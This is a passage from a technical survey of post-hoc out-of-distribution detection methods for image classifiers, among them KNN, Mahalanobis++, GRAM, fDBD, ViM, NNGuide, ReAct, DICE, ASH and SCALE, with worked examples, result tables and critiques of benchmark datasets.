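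The setting k determines how many training images must lie near an input for it to count as familiar. With k = 1, a single odd training image near an OOD input can make that input look familiar. With a very large k, the k-th neighbour of an ordinary image may belong to another class, so even ID images look far from the training data. Sun and colleagues chose k on validation data and used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

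Normalisation matters even more, lowering FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points in a test on an ImageNet network. The ID features in that network were longer than the OOD features, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without normalisation, ID images could therefore be farther from their neighbours than OOD images.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable threshold, KNN makes the same decisions as a classifier based on an estimate of the density of the ID features. A short distance to the k-th neighbour means many training points are packed into a small region. They assume that OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. Near-OOD images may well break this assumption, since the network can map them into the middle of a training class.

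KNN has to store the features of the training images. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, at 2,048 four-byte numbers each, that takes about 10.5 GB, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs only 1,000 means and one matrix, about 25 MB. But KNN doesn't seem to need all the images. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of them and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, average FPR95 went from 54.68% to 54.32%, and the time per image fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for MSP.

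### An example in which the two scores disagree

Suppose a class contains two kinds of picture, such as whole cars and close-ups of dashboards, and the network gives them different features. A small example has two features and four training images, with feature vectors (5, 0), (4.8, 1.4), (1.4, 4.8) and (0, 5). The first two images form one cluster and the last two form another.

The class mean is (2.8, 2.8), which lies in the empty space between the clusters. Each feature has a variance of 4.66, and the covariance between them is −4.48. The ID input in the table belongs to the first cluster, and the OOD input lands exactly on the class mean.

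| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (4.9, 0.7) | (2.8, 2.8) |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0 |
| Features at unit length | (0.99, 0.14) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance to the second-nearest neighbour | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The Mahalanobis score gives the OOD input the highest possible value, even though no training image has similar features, because a single mean per class can't represent the gap between two clusters. KNN with k = 2 ranks the two inputs correctly because no training features lie in the OOD input's direction.

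### The original KNN results

Sun and colleagues report results for two kinds of network. KNN is the score on a classifier trained with cross-entropy, and KNN+ is the same score on a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. SSD+ uses Mahalanobis distance on contrastive features. The networks are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s for ImageNet. Each cell gives average FPR95, then average AUROC, in percent.

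| Training loss and score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 57.67 / 90.86 | 66.95 / 81.99 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 38.02 / 93.05 | 58.41 / 86.17 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 37.94 / 86.50 | 87.43 / 55.47 |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 29.15 / 94.55 | 54.68 / 84.37 |
| Contrastive, SSD+ | 16.52 / 97.15 | 63.24 / 80.09 |
| Contrastive, KNN+ | 11.07 / 97.93 | 38.47 / 90.91 |

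The abstract reports a 24.77-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet, but this compares KNN+ with SSD+, which both use contrastively trained networks. Someone with an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it to get that result. The contrastive networks also trained for longer (500 epochs on CIFAR-10, against 100), so the gap between KNN and KNN+ may not come from the loss alone.

On the ordinary ImageNet classifier, KNN had a lower average FPR95 than energy but also a lower AUROC. Its advantage in FPR95 came entirely from Textures, one of the four OOD datasets, where KNN accepted 10.90% of the images and energy accepted 53.72%. Energy had a lower FPR95 on each of the other three (iNaturalist, SUN and Places), averaging 59.97% against 68.93% for KNN.

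The Textures result also needs care, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found an object from an ImageNet class in 25.6% of the 400 random images they inspected from that dataset. If that share holds for the whole dataset, KNN must have rejected more than half of the images that contain such objects, and the benchmark counted those rejections as successes. A plausible reading is that KNN is good at detecting an unusual kind of picture, such as a close-up of a pattern, whether or not the object in it is new.

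### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the features

KNN normalises the features and the usual Mahalanobis score doesn't, so comparing them on an ordinary classifier changes both the normalisation and the distance measure. Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis score with normalised features.

Their starting point is a property of Gaussians in many dimensions. The squared length of a Gaussian vector is a sum over many directions, and the random variations largely average out. If the features of a class were Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance V, almost all of them would have a length close to

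√(trace(V) + ‖μ_c‖²)

where the trace is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the features of SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The real lengths varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them.

This variation harms detection. Images with short features got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the score accepted many OOD images. This happens because classes differ in average feature length, and a class with short features has a mean near the origin, close to any short vector. The same problem helps explain why the score often wrongly accepted synthetic test images, such as plain black ones, as ID. These images produce little activity in the network, so their features are short.

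Müller and Hein's solution, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length, both when estimating the class means and covariance and when scoring a new image. For SwinV2-B, this normalisation brought the variances of individual classes closer to the shared variance, lowering a measure of the difference from 0.26 to 0.12. The features also became closer to Gaussian, though not exactly so.

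Normalisation lowered SwinV2-B's average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 41.6% to 26.7%. The original score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of 17 kinds of synthetic image, while the normalised score was below 10% on all 17. Across 44 ImageNet networks, normalisation lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The relative version of the score improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

Normalisation made the score worse on only three of the 44 networks. Two were ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, whose features already had nearly the lengths expected under a Gaussian. For one of these, normalisation left the variance measure at 0.05. Normalisation therefore improved the score where the Gaussian assumption had failed and made it slightly worse where the assumption already held, which is good evidence for Müller and Hein's explanation. The third exception was a ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from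 49.5% to 52.0%.

Mahalanobis++ also had a lower FPR95 than KNN on all 44 networks, averaging 34.9% against 48.9%. This weakens the case that the Gaussian model was the main problem with Mahalanobis distance. When both methods ignore feature length, using the covariance matrix seems to help more than avoiding assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Normalising the features corrects the Mahalanobis ranking even in the two-cluster example. The squared distance becomes 6.0 for the OOD input and 0.99 for the ID input, because the normalised features lie on an arc and their mean falls inside it.

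Sun and colleagues' results for contrastive networks fit this picture less well. SSD+ did much worse than KNN+ on ImageNet, even though, according to Müller and Hein, it also normalises its features. Müller and Hein found the two approaches close on a contrastive ResNet-50 they chose, with 44.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 47.0% for KNN. The papers used different OOD images, so both results could be right.

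Discarding length completely may also be a mistake. Janiak and colleagues divide h by ‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied between networks and datasets. They chose β from the geometry of the ID features, without any OOD images, and typically got better results than with β fixed at 0 or 1. *MahaVar* (2026) keeps the unit-length features but also measures how much an image's distances to the class means vary.

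### GRAM and fDBD

All of these scores look only at the last features. GRAM, which Sastry and Oore (2019) introduced in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, checks the layers throughout the network. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of activations that shows where in the image the layer found some pattern. For each pair of channels, GRAM multiplies the activations at every position and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two patterns occur together. If F holds the layer's activations, with one row per channel, the table of all these sums is the Gram matrix:

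G = F Fᵀ

GRAM also computes versions with the activations first raised to a power of up to 10, which gives more weight to the strongest ones. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class. A new image gets no penalty for an entry inside the range of its predicted class. Outside the range, the penalty is how far the entry falls beyond the nearest limit, as a fraction of that limit. For example, a value of 5 where the training range was 2 to 4 gets a penalty of (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. GRAM adds up the penalties in each layer, divides by that layer's average penalty on held-out ID images, sums over the layers, and takes the negative of the total as the score.

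Sastry and Oore tested 24 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, and GRAM caught the most OOD images in 15 of them. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 2.4% of the SVHN images, against 12.2% for the full Mahalanobis method, which they had tuned on OOD samples. But they report that GRAM does poorly on near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 images given to a CIFAR-10 network. The earlier layers were the most useful for detection, and other researchers use Gram matrices to describe the style and texture of images. GRAM therefore probably detects unfamiliar textures and patterns more than unfamiliar kinds of object, which would explain why it does poorly on OOD images that look much like the training set.

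Later comparisons have revived interest in GRAM. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, and GRAM was the best method on every category of OOD image in it. According to the paper, however, the structure of these images favours feature-based methods. Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM's performance hardly declined on networks trained for high accuracy.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measure a different distance, from h to the boundaries between classes. Their method, fDBD, asks how far the features would have to move before the network changed its prediction from class m to another class c. Since the last layer is linear, the boundary where the two logits are equal is flat, and the distance to it is

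D_c = |z_m − z_c| / ‖w_m − w_c‖

where w_m and w_c are the two classes' weight vectors. For the nearest boundary, this is the exact distance. For other classes it is a lower bound, because the features might have to move farther for class c to beat every other class as well. The score averages D_c over all the classes except m and divides by the distance from h to the mean μ of all the training features:

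S(x) = average of D_c / ‖h − μ‖

The numerator contains only gaps between logits, which also determine MSP, so fDBD isn't purely a feature-space score. Far from μ, these gaps grow in proportion to the distance, which pushes softmax confidence towards 1. fDBD divides by that distance, which cancels the growth, so the score levels off. On ImageNet, the division raised AUROC on Textures from 86.79% to 92.12%, although the distance from μ alone did worse than chance there, with an AUROC of 41.92%.

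fDBD has no settings to tune and stores no training features beyond their mean. On an ordinary ResNet-50, Liu and Qin report an average FPR95 of 51.19%, against 53.97% for KNN, and an AUROC of 89.26% against 85.01%. The methods made very different errors. KNN accepted far fewer of the Textures images, 11.77% against 37.50%, while fDBD did better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, fDBD had an FPR95 of 31.09% and KNN 33.66%, and fDBD took 0.53 milliseconds per image instead of 1.95. The lead over KNN was also small across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, where fDBD averaged 47.8%, far behind the 34.9% of Mahalanobis++.

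## What does ViM gain by combining features with logits?

Energy scores and distance-based scores tend to miss different images. ViM (virtual-logit matching) is designed to combine the advantages of both by adding a measurement of the features to the energy score.

### What the last layer discards

The last layer computes the logits z = Wᵀh + b from the features h. Moving h in any direction d with Wᵀd = 0 leaves every logit unchanged. These directions make up the null space of Wᵀ, which has at least 1,048 dimensions in a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

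Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers altered images heavily but changed their features only within the null space. The altered images resembled nothing in the training set, but the network's confidence stayed high. The same researchers proposed NuSA, a score based on the angle between h and the directions that the last layer uses. On BiT, a convolutional network related to ResNet, NuSA had an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, compared with 86.92% for the best score computed from logits or probabilities alone.

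NuSA's subspace depends only on the weights W. ViM instead computes its subspace from the directions in which the training images' features vary most, and measures how far a new image's features lie from that subspace.

### How ViM works

The first step removes the bias b. We subtract the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b from the features, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The shifted features g = h − o then satisfy

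z = Wᵀg

This is exact if the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as classes. Otherwise it is usually an approximation.

Next, we put the shifted features of the training images into a matrix M, with one row per image, and compute the eigenvectors of MᵀM. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, which contains most of the training features' spread around o. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 training images and set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others. The results changed little over a wide range of D.

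If the columns of R are the remaining eigenvectors, the residual is the length of the part of g that lies outside the principal subspace:

r(x) = ‖Rᵀg‖

Minus this length is a score in its own right, called Residual. To combine it with the logits, ViM multiplies r by a constant:

α = (average largest logit) / (average residual), both over training images

The product αr is the "virtual logit". ViM appends it to the real logits as if it belonged to an extra class, meaning "none of the above", and applies softmax. The extra class gets the probability

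p₀ = exp(αr) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) + exp(αr))

A high p₀ suggests that the image is OOD. To get a score that is higher for ID images, take the logarithm of (1 − p₀)/p₀, which gives

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − αr(x)

S falls whenever p₀ rises, so the two rank the images in opposite order. The first term of S is the energy score, so ViM is the energy score minus a multiple of the residual. The extra class is only a way to derive that formula.

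Choosing α to match the averages gives the two terms a similar size, but the ranking depends on how much each term varies between images. If every image had a residual of 5, αr could be large and still have no effect on the ranking. When Wang and colleagues multiplied α by various factors, the original value worked best overall, but other values worked better on some datasets.

Like Mahalanobis distance, Residual is sensitive to deviations along directions in which the training features hardly vary. But it ignores the first D principal directions, weights the rest equally and doesn't use class information, which ViM gets from the energy term.

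### Two images with the same logits

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with logits z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₂. The bias is zero, so o is zero too. Across the training images, the first two features vary widely and the third stays close to zero. With D = 2, the residual is the absolute value of the third feature. If the largest logit averages 8 on the training images and the residual averages 1, then α = 8.

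| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (8, 2, 0.5) | (8, 2, 1.5) |
| Logits | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |
| MSP | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| Energy | 8.002 | 8.002 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Virtual logit | 4 | 12 |
| Probability of the extra class | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| ViM score | 4.002 | −3.998 |

MSP and energy can't separate the two images, while ViM gives B a much lower score. ViM can do this only because the training images don't use the third feature. If they had varied more in that feature than in one of the others, it would have become part of the principal subspace, and A and B would have had the same residual.

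### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared ViM with eight other scores on six ImageNet networks. The first three networks in the table are convolutional and the last three are transformers. The OOD images came from OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

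| Network | Energy | Residual | Best score other than ViM | ViM | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 (Mahalanobis) | 90.91 | 4.29 |
| RepVGG | 76.38 | 84.19 | 86.07 (Mahalanobis) | 87.81 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.08 | 87.01 | 88.33 (Mahalanobis) | 89.22 | 0.89 |
| ViT | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.02 (Mahalanobis) | 96.23 | 0.21 |
| Swin | 87.77 | 92.88 | 92.88 (Residual) | 94.11 | 1.23 |
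| DeiT | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.03 (Mahalanobis) | 85.25 | 0.22 |

ViM's average was higher than either of its parts' on all six networks, which is good evidence that the two terms contain different information. Its lead over the best rival is much less consistent. The abstract reports the result on BiT, where the lead was by far the largest. On ViT, Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on two of the four datasets. On DeiT, ViM had the best average AUROC but only the sixth-best FPR95, at 69.95%, which was worse than even MSP's 66.43%.

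The choice of datasets also helped ViM on BiT. ImageNet-O contains images that a classifier gets confidently wrong, so it is bound to be hard for confidence-based scores. Two of the datasets also contain many images that aren't OOD. In random samples, Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from ImageNet classes in 20.2% of ImageNet-O images and in 20.0% of Textures images, even after removing four overlapping categories, as in the ViM experiments. The figures for OpenImage-O and iNaturalist were 4.9% and 2.5%. Averaged over just these two cleaner datasets, ViM no longer leads on BiT. It gets 90.4%, while KL matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, gets 91.0%. ViM ties with Mahalanobis distance on ViT and keeps a lead of 0.3 to 2.4 points on the other four networks.

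The transformer results also complicate the explanation that ViM recovers information the last layer discards. ViT-B/16 and the DeiT model have 768 features and 1,000 classes, so the last layer need not discard any. Residual still beat energy by more than 11 points on DeiT. It probably adds information about where the training features lie, which the energy formula doesn't use even if the logits preserve every detail of h.

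### Why Textures is easier than iNaturalist, on some networks

On BiT, Residual had an AUROC of 97.66% on Textures but 76.76% on iNaturalist. The average residual was 8.16 for Textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest average of the four OOD datasets. Close-ups of patterns apparently produce features in directions that are rare for ordinary ImageNet photographs. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant contains leaves, petals and a natural background, as many ImageNet photographs do, so its features mostly stay within the principal subspace.

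Wang and colleagues add that telling similar species apart requires information about individual classes, which Residual lacks. Energy supplies some of it, and ViM's AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 89.30%, still only third behind KL matching (92.95%) and ReAct (91.45%).

This pattern doesn't extend to all networks. Residual did better on Textures than on iNaturalist with all three convolutional networks, but worse with all three transformers. With Swin, it scored 91.31% on Textures and 98.89% on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViT responds strongly to local patches, so its features for a texture can resemble those for familiar images even when no whole object is visible. They didn't test this explanation. Whatever the reason, the size of the residual depends on the network as well as the image.

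### OpenImage-O and the risk of a narrow test set

Wang and colleagues warn that a test set with a central theme, such as Textures, "might be easy to be 'hacked'". A score that happens to react to that theme can do very well on the set without being good at detecting OOD images in general. To estimate this risk, they took the highest AUROC among the nine scores on BiT for each test set and subtracted the average. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist, 10.52 on Textures and 14.39 on ImageNet-O.

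A large gap doesn't prove hacking, since a hard but fair test could also separate good scores from bad ones. But the warning also applies to ViM, which had the highest AUROC on Textures and ImageNet-O, the two datasets with the largest gaps.

They built OpenImage-O to be broader. They started with the 125,436 test images of OpenImages, which come from the photo site Flickr and weren't collected from a list of class names. For each image, a classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes. Labellers saw each class name with the most similar ImageNet photograph, then decided whether the image belonged to any of the classes or marked it "difficult". At least two people judged each image independently, and it stayed in the set only if they agreed it was OOD.

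Labelling each image is more reliable than excluding whole categories by name, but this procedure can miss an object whose class isn't among the ten suggestions. This may explain some of the 4.9% of images in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects.

### Other ways to combine scores

NNGuide, which Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced, multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to the training images. It stores the features of 1% of the training images along with their energy scores. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity to each stored image and multiplies it by that image's energy. If E is the energy score and G is the average of the ten largest products, the score is

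S(x) = E(x) · G(x)

An image therefore scores high only if it has both high energy and features similar to those of confidently classified training images. On a ResNet-50, averaged over five OOD datasets, energy had an AUROC of 90.80% and KNN 90.19%. Adding the two scores gave 92.27%, and NNGuide gave 92.89%, so most of the AUROC gain came from simply combining the scores. NNGuide's design lowered FPR95 further, from 34.03% for the sum to 27.81%.

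*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) splits the features into a part that matters for classification and a part that hardly does. The first part worked better for detecting near-OOD images and the second for far-OOD images, which fits Residual's success on textures. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a subspace measurement called PLUS to existing scores. Adding it to ViM raised average near-OOD AUROC from 77.84% to 80.35%, but far-OOD AUROC only from 93.80% to 94.06%, so ViM seems to miss useful information mainly on near-OOD images.

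*TriScore*, from October 2026, combines three signals. The first is energy after subtracting each class's average logit. The second estimates the smallest change to the features that would close the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logits. The third measures how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore rescales each signal using ID images, then gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image.

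TriScore's main test used ImageNet images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. These images still show ImageNet classes, so they aren't OOD by the label-based definition. TriScore had the best average AUROC of 16 methods on all four networks, but its averages were only between 62% and 72%. On ordinary OOD images, its average was 82.67%, below ViM's 85.44% and GEN's 86.23%.

None of TriScore, ViM, KNN and GEN fell below 80% on any of the four networks, while several other scores collapsed on at least one. The paper stresses this result for TriScore, but GEN achieved it using only the softmax probabilities, so combining signals is not the only way to avoid a collapse. TriScore's specific three signals may not be essential either. Combining the rankings from GEN, KNN and MSP gave an average of 66.8% on the altered images, against 65.8% for TriScore, though it requires storing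 and searching the training features.

### Does combining remove the dependence on the setting?

Adding the two terms can help when one of them fails. On the ViT in the TriScore experiments, energy had an AUROC of 70.70% on ordinary OOD images and ViM had 84.93%. But the sum can also do worse than its stronger term alone, as in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images. On microscope images of cells, the far-OOD AUROC was 92.35% for Residual, 84.45% for energy and 84.78% for ViM, which lost almost all of Residual's advantage over energy.

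The opposite happened on the same benchmark's near-OOD images of surgery. Energy had an AUROC of 40.18%, worse than guessing, yet ViM (81.14%) did better than Residual alone (76.99%). This may be because longer feature vectors tend to have both larger logits and larger residuals. Subtracting one term from the other would then cancel variation that has little to do with whether an image is OOD. So the AUROCs of two scores are not enough to predict how well they will work together.

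NNGuide's results vary just as much. On MobileNet, a small convolutional network, Park and colleagues report 81.26% for NNGuide, well above energy (68.85%) and KNN (75.22%). ViM scored 73.59%, below MSP's 79.46%. On the medical images, NNGuide averaged 51.59% on near-OOD, close to energy's 48.81% and far below KNN's 71.58%. Park and colleagues caution that NNGuide depends on both of its components.

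ViM can fail when neither its residual nor its energy term detects an input. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM failed several simple tests with synthetic images on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one pre-trained ViT, it accepted every plain white image, while MSP accepted none. The cause may be short feature vectors, as with Mahalanobis distance. The residual can't be longer than the shifted feature vector, so when that vector is short, detection depends on the energy term.

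In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) studied which scores to combine. They started with 28 scores and tried four ways of combining them, from a majority vote to statistical models of how the scores vary together on ID images. The table shows the best sets that a search found using one of these models, a copula, with AUROC in percent.

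| Setting | Best single score | AUROC | Selected combination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | KNN | 90.7 | KNN, energy | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | GRAM | 93.3 | KNN, GRAM, ViM | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | GEN | 80.4 | Entropy, GEN, relative Mahalanobis, ViM | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | GRAM | 86.6 | KNN, GRAM, ODIN with ReAct, relative Mahalanobis | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | Entropy | 83.8 | KNN, entropy, MaxLogit with ASH, ODIN with ASH | 85.1 |
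| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | Energy with SCALE | 93.0 | Energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, MaxLogit with SCALE, ViM | 95.8 |

Combining scores helped most on far-OOD images and hardly at all on near-OOD images for the two CIFAR datasets. Combining more than four scores brought no clear further gain. The best combination was different in all six settings, so a user still has to choose scores that suit the network and the images.

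That decision also used information a user may not have. Novello and colleagues selected the sets using half of the OOD test images and measured the results on the other half, so the selection and test images contained the same kinds of OOD image. They also tried selecting sets using outlier images from separate datasets. Many of the resulting combinations balanced near-OOD and far-OOD detection better than any single score, but the selection still required outliers that resembled the real ones closely enough.

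## Why does clipping, pruning or scaling activations help?

ReAct, ASH and SCALE all edit the penultimate-layer features before computing the energy score. ReAct caps the large features, ASH sets the small ones to zero, and SCALE multiplies all of them by a number that depends on the image. It isn't obvious why these edits help, and researchers' explanations partly conflict.

Suppose a network has four features, and the predicted class gives each of them a weight of 1, with no bias. The largest logit is then the sum of the features, and the energy score is practically the same number if the other logits are much lower. An input with the peaked features (5, 3, 1, 1) and one with the flatter features (3, 3, 2, 2) both have a logit of 10, so their energy scores are nearly equal. Editing the features can separate the scores, which helps if the kind of input that is more often ID gets the higher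 score.

### ReAct caps the largest activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) averaged each of the 2,048 features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 over many ID images and over the plant photographs in iNaturalist. The averages were nearly the same for every feature on ID images but varied much more on iNaturalist, where a few were very high. Three other OOD datasets showed the same pattern. Because a logit is a weighted sum of features, a few very large features can give an image a high energy score even if it belongs to no known class.

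Part of this contrast may arise simply because the ImageNet averages mix 1,000 classes, so a feature that is high for only a few of them ends up with a moderate average. The iNaturalist images are all plants, and averages over a handful of similar ImageNet classes might be just as uneven.

ReAct replaces each feature with

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

and computes the logits and the energy from the capped features. The cap c is the same for all features and is set at a percentile of the activations on ID data. With c = 3, the peaked input becomes (3, 3, 1, 1) and its logit falls to 8, while the flat input keeps its 10. ReAct therefore favours the flat input.

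On the ResNet-50, capping activations at the 90th percentile lowered average FPR95 over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures from 58.41% to 31.43%. The reduction was large on iNaturalist (55.72% to 20.38%) and small on Textures (53.72% to 47.30%). Reductions were also smaller on other networks. For a ResNet-18, FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61% with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, but only from 35.60% to 32.91% with CIFAR-10.

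The choice of percentile matters a great deal, as these results for the ImageNet network show.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | ID accuracy with capped features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | ∞ | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
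| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

ReAct beats plain energy with any cap between the 80th and the 99th percentile, but does much worse than plain energy at the 65th. At that level it clips about a third of the ID activations, including many that the network needs to recognise its classes. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise in place of OOD data, so they didn't tune it on the test sets. Taking the label from the uncapped features avoids the loss of accuracy.

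### The rectified-Gaussian argument for ReAct

Sun and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. Each feature of an ID image is a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative draws replaced by zero, as a ReLU would do. Capping at c then lowers the average feature by

E[h − h̄] = σ φ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This reduction grows quickly with σ. For μ = 0.5 and c = 1, it is 0.042 when σ = 0.5 and 0.198 when σ = 1.

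For OOD images, the model uses a Gaussian with its right side stretched and its left side squeezed, to match the skew in the real averages. This skew also increases the reduction from capping. With σ = 0.5, making the right side 1.4 times as wide raises the reduction from 0.042 to 0.137. OOD features are both more spread out and more skewed than in-distribution features, so capping lowers them more on average.

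The last step, from features to logits, is weaker. The derivation assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues say this loses no generality, because adding the same positive constant to every weight leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But it raises the energy score by the constant times the sum of the features. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with ordinary training. Gradient descent with weight decay brings the average of the classes' weight vectors close to zero, so the classes' weight sums also average about zero and can't all be clearly positive.

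Sun and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they don't impose it in their experiments. They also report that adding a positive constant to the weights improved detection with ReAct. So the model gives good reason to expect capping to lower OOD features more than ID features, but the evidence for the effect on the scores comes mainly from the experiments.

Sun and colleagues suggest that OOD images produce such features because of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit in the network using its mean and variance on the training data. These statistics are wrong for OOD images. When they recomputed them on a batch of OOD images, the uneven pattern disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This can't be used as a detector, because it requires knowing which images are OOD. Treating the two groups differently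 could also by itself make them easier to separate. Batch normalisation can't be the whole cause, because networks trained with two other kinds of normalisation had similarly erratic OOD features, and ReAct lowered their FPR95 by 14.70 and 23.54 points.

### DICE prunes weights

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the weights of the last layer instead of the features. It multiplies each weight by the feature it applies to and averages the product over the training images to estimate the weight's typical contribution to its class. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions, sets the rest to zero (70% of the weights on ImageNet), and computes the energy from the new logits. Because a ResNet's features are never negative, negative weights have the lowest contributions and are removed first. Sun and Li argue that weights of little use for ID images mostly add random variation for OOD images.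 If the contributions are independent, dropping any set of them lowers the variance of the logit by the sum of their variances. But dropping 70% of the weights at random raised FPR95 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 58.41% to 76.28%, whereas DICE lowered it to 34.75%, so the choice of weights must matter more than the drop in variance. DICE and ReAct together lowered FPR95 to 27.25%.

### ASH removes most of the features

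ReAct leaves small features alone and cuts the large ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did nearly the opposite. Their method, ASH, takes the p-th percentile of an image's own features as a threshold t and sets every feature below t to zero. It comes in three versions, which treat the surviving features differently:

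- **ASH-P** (prune) leaves them unchanged.
- **ASH-B** (binarise) sets them all to s/n, where s is the sum of the features before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
- **ASH-S** (scale) multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of the features before pruning divided by the sum after pruning.

With p = 50, ASH removes the lower half of the activations in the example. ASH-P gives (5, 3, 0, 0) for the peaked input and (3, 3, 0, 0) for the flat one. ASH-B gives (5, 5, 0, 0) for both, because both had a total of 10. For ASH-S, the peaked input has r = 10/8 = 1.25, which gives a multiplier of 3.49, and the flat input has r = 10/6 = 1.67, which gives 5.29.

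Later descriptions of ASH-B don't always match the original. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) defines it as setting the surviving activations to their own mean. That would give (4, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0), so the peaked input would score higher instead of tying. Anyone comparing ASH-B results should check which formula the code uses.

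ASH needs no training data because it computes a separate threshold from each image. When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of a ResNet-50's features, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.13% to 74.98%. They also pruned 65% of the features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10, which still gave an FPR95 of 45.37%, better than plain energy. Knowing only which features are largest therefore reveals a good deal about whether an image is OOD.

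The ASH paper conjectures that pruning helps because it cleans up the redundant features that large networks produce. An appendix invites other researchers to find out why ASH works.

### SCALE keeps every feature

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, took up that invitation. They concluded that the scaling in ASH-S does the work and that the pruning gets in its way. Their method, SCALE, uses the same r but removes nothing:

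h′ = exp(r) · h, where r = Q / Q_p

Q is the sum of all the features, and Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. The ratio r = Q/Q_p is higher when an image's activation is spread more evenly across the features. If a few features hold nearly all of the activation, r is close to 1 and the multiplier is close to 2.72.

The table shows the edited logits for the two example inputs, with ReAct's cap at 3 and a percentile of 50 for the other methods.

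| Method | Peaked (5, 3, 1, 1) | Flat (3, 3, 2, 2) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no edit | 10 | 10 | neither |
| ReAct | 8 | 10 | flat |
| ASH-P | 8 | 6 | peaked |
| ASH-B | 10 | 10 | neither |
| ASH-S | 27.9 | 31.8 | flat |
| SCALE | 34.9 | 52.9 | flat |

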